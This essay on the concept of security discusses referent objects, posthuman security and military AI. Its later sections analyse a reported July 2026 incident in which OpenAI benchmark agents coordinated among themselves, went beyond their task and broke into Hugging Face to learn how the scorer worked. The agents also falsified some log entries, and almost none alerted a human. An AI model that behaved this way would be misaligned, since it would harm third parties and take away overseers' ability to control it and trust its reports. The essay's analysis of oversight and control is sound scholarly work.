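If the referent object is the state of Arland, the faster system improves security because it saves 60 of Arland's soldiers. The civilian deaths count in that judgement only if they harm Arland, perhaps by damaging its reputation. If the referent object is every individual in the war, the faster system makes security worse because 30 more people die in total.

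For humanity as a whole, a difference of 30 deaths in one war matters much less than whether fast targeting changes the risk of a far larger war. If it raised the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives. It would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered that chance by the same amount by ending the war sooner. Arland's government should care about this risk too, but it will count only part of the loss if it counts only its own citizens.

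Focusing on the security of "the individual" instead of the state therefore settles little until we specify which individuals. Baldwin allowed for "some, most, or all". Arland's soldiers are individuals too, and a government that protects only its own people reaches the same conclusion as one that protects the state.

Buzan saw clashes between the security of individuals and that of states as contradictions within the concept of security. Baldwin thought they were ordinary conflicts between people who want different things protected. The example supports Baldwin, since a single definition produces all three verdicts. But that definition doesn't determine which verdict should prevail. Baldwin cites Wolfers's view that sacrificing other values for security makes a policy "a subject for moral judgment". The laws of war also leave room for judgement. They forbid attacks whose expected harm to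 civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but don't specify how much harm would be excessive for destroying one launcher.

People may decide whose security matters without noticing. Cudworth and Hobden (2025), in *Are we Posthuman yet?*, recount Lauren Wilcox's study of a drone attack on Afghan civilians. The civilians were unarmed and had stopped to pray, but the military mistook them for insurgents and read their harmless behaviour as preparation for something sinister. Wilcox argues that the Predator crew identified closely with the troops on the ground and feared for them, and that this concern for the troops' security helped turn the civilians into targets. Better image recognition might have shown the crew that the civilians were unarmed, but it would not have changed whose safety the crew had in mind.

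### Security beyond the human

Some scholars give animals, ecosystems and machines a place in the study of security, in approaches loosely called "posthuman security". These approaches combine two claims that are easy to confuse: that things other than humans help to cause security and insecurity, and that some of these things deserve security themselves.

Cudworth and Hobden trace much of the claim about causes to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated objects as participants in social life. Jonathan Austin, who applied Latour's ideas to international politics, argues that anyone who supports gun control already believes that things play a part in what people do with them. Austin also compares the flights from which Argentina's dictatorship threw prisoners in the 1970s and 1980s with the flights that carried American prisoners in the "war on terror". He attributes the differences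 between them to the aircraft rather than the type of government, since the American planes were safer and had a longer range.

Lavender and Maven fit this approach well, since both affect what officers see and how fast they act. But Cudworth and Hobden reject the idea that people and things are equal participants. A person can support gun control without blaming a gun and its owner equally. They argue that a machine's influence depends on the human institutions around it. This is sensible, and it leaves the fairly modest claim that tools matter as causes, which Baldwin's question "by what means?" already allows for.

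The claim that non-humans deserve security goes further, because it changes whom security is for. Armies have long used animals, and dogs have searched for mines in Ukraine. Matthew Leep, whose work Cudworth and Hobden discuss, asks what people owe to animals that suffer in wars. An army that considered a mine dog's life worth protecting for the dog's own sake would have a new referent object, although the dangers to the dog would be familiar.

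David Welch's *Security* gives the most systematic account of this kind. Its basic unit is a pair consisting of a threat and a referent. A ship may be safe from icebergs but not from torpedoes, so it makes little sense to call it secure in general. Welch also treats security as an objective condition. Most passengers on the Titanic felt safe, but they were not, and no official declaration could have made them safe. He therefore rejects Wæver's view that security is a speech act.

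Welch decides what deserves protection by asking where value comes from. Something has intrinsic value if it matters in itself, and extrinsic value if it helps to bring about something that does. He argues that neither individual humans nor humanity as a whole has intrinsic value, and that the things that do are not uniquely human, so humans are not the only "valuers" whose interests count. He therefore ranks protecting the ecosphere, meaning the living world and the parts of the planet that sustain it, above protecting anything else. In his view, states deserve protection only if they perform well, and a government that spends heavily on minor dangers and neglects large ones can itself be a major threat to its state.

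Applying Welch's account to the war between Arland and Borland would mean counting burnt forests and poisoned rivers as well as human deaths, and asking whether each government was worth defending. This would be difficult in practice because people who disagree about intrinsic value will rank the referents differently. Welch admits that religious and other deep disagreements are a severe challenge to his argument.

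### Does security need a human subject?

Elke Schwarz (2017) argues in *Hybridity and Humility* that security and ethics are "fundamentally human constructs", and objects that thinking about them after or beyond the human may make them obsolete, or at least "deprive them of a clear referent". If the thing to be secured is a network of people, sensors and software, it is hard to say what would count as harming it. For example, replacing half the people with software might damage the network or improve it.

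This objection is strong when applied to networks but weaker when applied to animals, because a concept invented by humans can also apply to other species. Humans invented the concept of health, and vets apply it to horses. Security requires somebody for whom things can go badly, but that need not be a human. A dog can lose a leg or its life, and presumably has an interest in keeping both. A river has no such interest, so on Baldwin's scheme it belongs under "which values?", as something that people and animals have reason to protect.

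Schwarz worries more about the humans who remain. She borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean shame" for people's sense that they are inferior to their own machines. Her example is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who proposed an "ethical governor", software that would hold a lethal robot to the laws of war. Schwarz argues that such proposals replace the question of whether killing is right with whether machines would do it better. Arland's officers could make this mistake by comparing the error rates of two targeting systems without asking whether to attack the town at all.

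There is also a reason to distrust sweeping revisions of the concept of security. *From Technosystems to Cosmotechnics* (2026), a conference paper, observes that people also demanded a radical rethinking of security after earlier technological changes, including nuclear weapons. It warns that such demands can reinforce the ideas about technology that these developments promote and benefit from. A scholar who declares that AI has become a new subject of world politics may therefore promote AI unintentionally.

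### An AI system as something to secure

A trained model is valuable, and its owner can lose that value while still having the file. If Borland steals a copy of Arland's targeting model, Arland keeps the original but loses its advantage, because Borland can test camouflage against the copy until something works. If Borland secretly alters the original, Arland has a file that looks intact but gives bad advice, and once officers stop trusting the model, it is about as useless as if somebody had deleted it. Welch makes a similar point about data, which need both physical storage and shared practices that give them meaning, so an attacker can destroy them by damaging either.

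In all these cases the model belongs under "which values?", alongside ships and power stations. It would belong under "for whom?" only if things could go well or badly for the system itself. Nobody has shown this of any present system, and a model that writes about fearing deletion may only be repeating what people write. If an AI system did have interests, Baldwin's definition would cover it unchanged. It would still be unclear what to protect, because many agents can run on one set of weights, and shutting down an agent may end its memories but leave the weights untouched.

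### What happened at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in, AI was itself the source of danger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model working by itself on a computer task, had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

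In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what happened next. They found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

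The agents divided up the work. An agent that was running out of computing budget handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, which then assigned tasks to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy". Agents announced "holds" and "vetoes" to stop each other from interfering with shared work. Other agents respected these in many cases, but the system sometimes failed. One agent, for example, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so others could check who sent them.

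The agents apparently had a narrow motive for breaking into Hugging Face, which was mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. An early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said that they broke in to steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. They didn't use those answers because they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had cheated. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

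OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared. They could apparently have submitted their answers and passed.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

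KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry ended with the events of 13 July, but OpenAI says its agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

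The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since they come from the message board and from transcripts covering most of the activity. The motives are less certain. The three investigators had six days, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, using a model that had also taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential details. Several readers objected to these terms in LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and one argued that the report was not independent in any sense. That seems too harsh, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and described the limits of their work at length. But they couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, which is what another developer would most need to know.

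### Accident, crime or attack

The programmer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyberattack" (Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The phrase is accurate if "accidental" describes OpenAI, which did not intend the break-in, and "cyberattack" describes its agents, which worked hard to achieve it.

| Event | Did anything aim at the target? | Did a person or government want it? | Who usually answers for it? |
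|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in a factory | No | No | The operator, if it was careless |
| Burglary | Yes | Yes, the burglar | The burglar |
| Attack by a state | Yes | Yes, a government | The state |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, several hundred agents | Apparently not | In dispute |

The agents looked for another way in when somebody blocked them, and they shared successful methods. The cause of an ordinary accident does not adapt like this, so a defender who treated the event as a malfunction would have underestimated it.

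Calling it a crime raises a different problem, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and no court can try a language model. A company can still break the law through carelessness. In August 2026, US state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records.

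This was also not an attack in the sense that matters to governments, because no state directed it and the agents had no political aim. Nobody at OpenAI had approved a rule that led the agents to Hugging Face, whereas the patrol boats that sank each other at the reef were following rules their owners had approved.

The same behaviour could still cause an international crisis. Suppose Arland's army tests its own hacking agents, and some of them break into Borland's air-defence network to look for clues about the test. Borland would see a skilled intrusion into a military system from Arland's computers. Like OpenAI, which was unaware for days, Arland would not know that anything had happened, so it could not use the hotline to say that it had not ordered the intrusion.

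Scale makes such an event more likely than tests of a single agent suggest. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 would ever start an attack of this kind. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents starts one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Once one agent has started, others that would never have begun alone may join. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. A developer that tested agents separately would measure how often they start on their own, which is one in 1,000, but not how many join after another has started.

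### Deterring, identifying and bargaining with an agent

Deterrence works on an agent only if the agent expects to lose something and changes its behaviour as a result. These agents did weigh some losses. One abandoned a risky experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task. But several accepted failure to help the others, especially when they believed they had already disqualified themselves. One wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, then apparently decided to go ahead because the information would help many others. A threat to shut such an agent down would have little effect, since its run was about to end anyway.

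The prospect of punishment helped cause the attack. The agents expected the scorer to fail any agent that cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. People do this too, but a human employee who fears an audit has more to lose than the agents did by breaking into another company.

Developers are easier to deter. Suppose, with invented figures, that better isolation would cost a company $20 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%. The isolation pays for itself if a break-in would cost the company more than

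$20 million / (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ $222 million

If courts and regulators impose smaller losses than that, a company that cares only about money will take the risk. Deterrence between states follows the same logic, and here it is applied to a company, which can understand a threat, remember it and pay.

Deterring a developer, however, requires identifying it. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, a post by the security company Vectra AI, points out that Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the intrusion. Investigators usually look for a group's habits and reused methods, and these agents had left few such signs. The source became known because OpenAI came forward. A company that expected a heavy fine might have kept quiet, so a penalty for the break-in should come with a much larger one for concealing it. The records may also be unreliable. Agents had falsified some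 entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications investigators found were only small, obvious tests.

Negotiation would have been hard to make binding, though it initially looks slightly more promising because the agents made requests of each other and kept some promises. No agent could speak for the other 700, and most of the leading ones stopped running on 12 July, so nobody could have held them to a bargain the next day. Telling the agents that the scorer didn't check their records might have removed much of their motive, but it would have meant letting them cheat.

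The remaining defences are the equivalent of Baldwin's building codes. Isolating agents properly, monitoring them, limiting what stolen credentials can open and keeping the ability to switch agents off all reduce damage whether or not an agent has intentions. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, without persuading anyone. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model, which it could do because the model ran on its own computers.

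### A new adversary or a failure of safety

On one reading, Hugging Face faced a new kind of adversary. The agents had a common aim and leaders, continued one another's work, and took part in the intrusion knowing that it was outside their task. None of this requires them to be conscious. It was useful for the staff who had to stop them to ask what they were looking for and what they would try next, as they would with human intruders.

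The attorneys general read the events differently, writing of OpenAI's "alarming misconduct" and its "inability to control" its products. The Iowa Attorney General's Office described the AI as a powerful tool let loose by a badly managed test. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also emphasises failed safeguards. According to the report, the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had also told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and left open a channel through which they could find each other. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

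The evidence supports the attorneys general on responsibility. People made every decision that put the agents in a position to attack, and they could have made different ones. Calling the agents a rogue adversary could help a developer avoid blame, much as blaming targeting software could help a general avoid it. It also overstates how independently the agents acted. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and their actions rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people.

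Even if the developer is at fault and should pay for the damage, its agents are still dangerous to others, and the people responsible for stopping them need to know how they behave. Treating the break-in only as one company's mistake would also make it look more unusual than it is. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and trace the worst of them to their causes in training.

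The comparison with a tool would be much less convincing if AI agents kept running on computers that their developer could not find, and pursued aims that outlasted any task. They would be hard to switch off, and fining the developer would not stop them. Governments would then face a lasting opponent with no territory to threaten and no government to contact.
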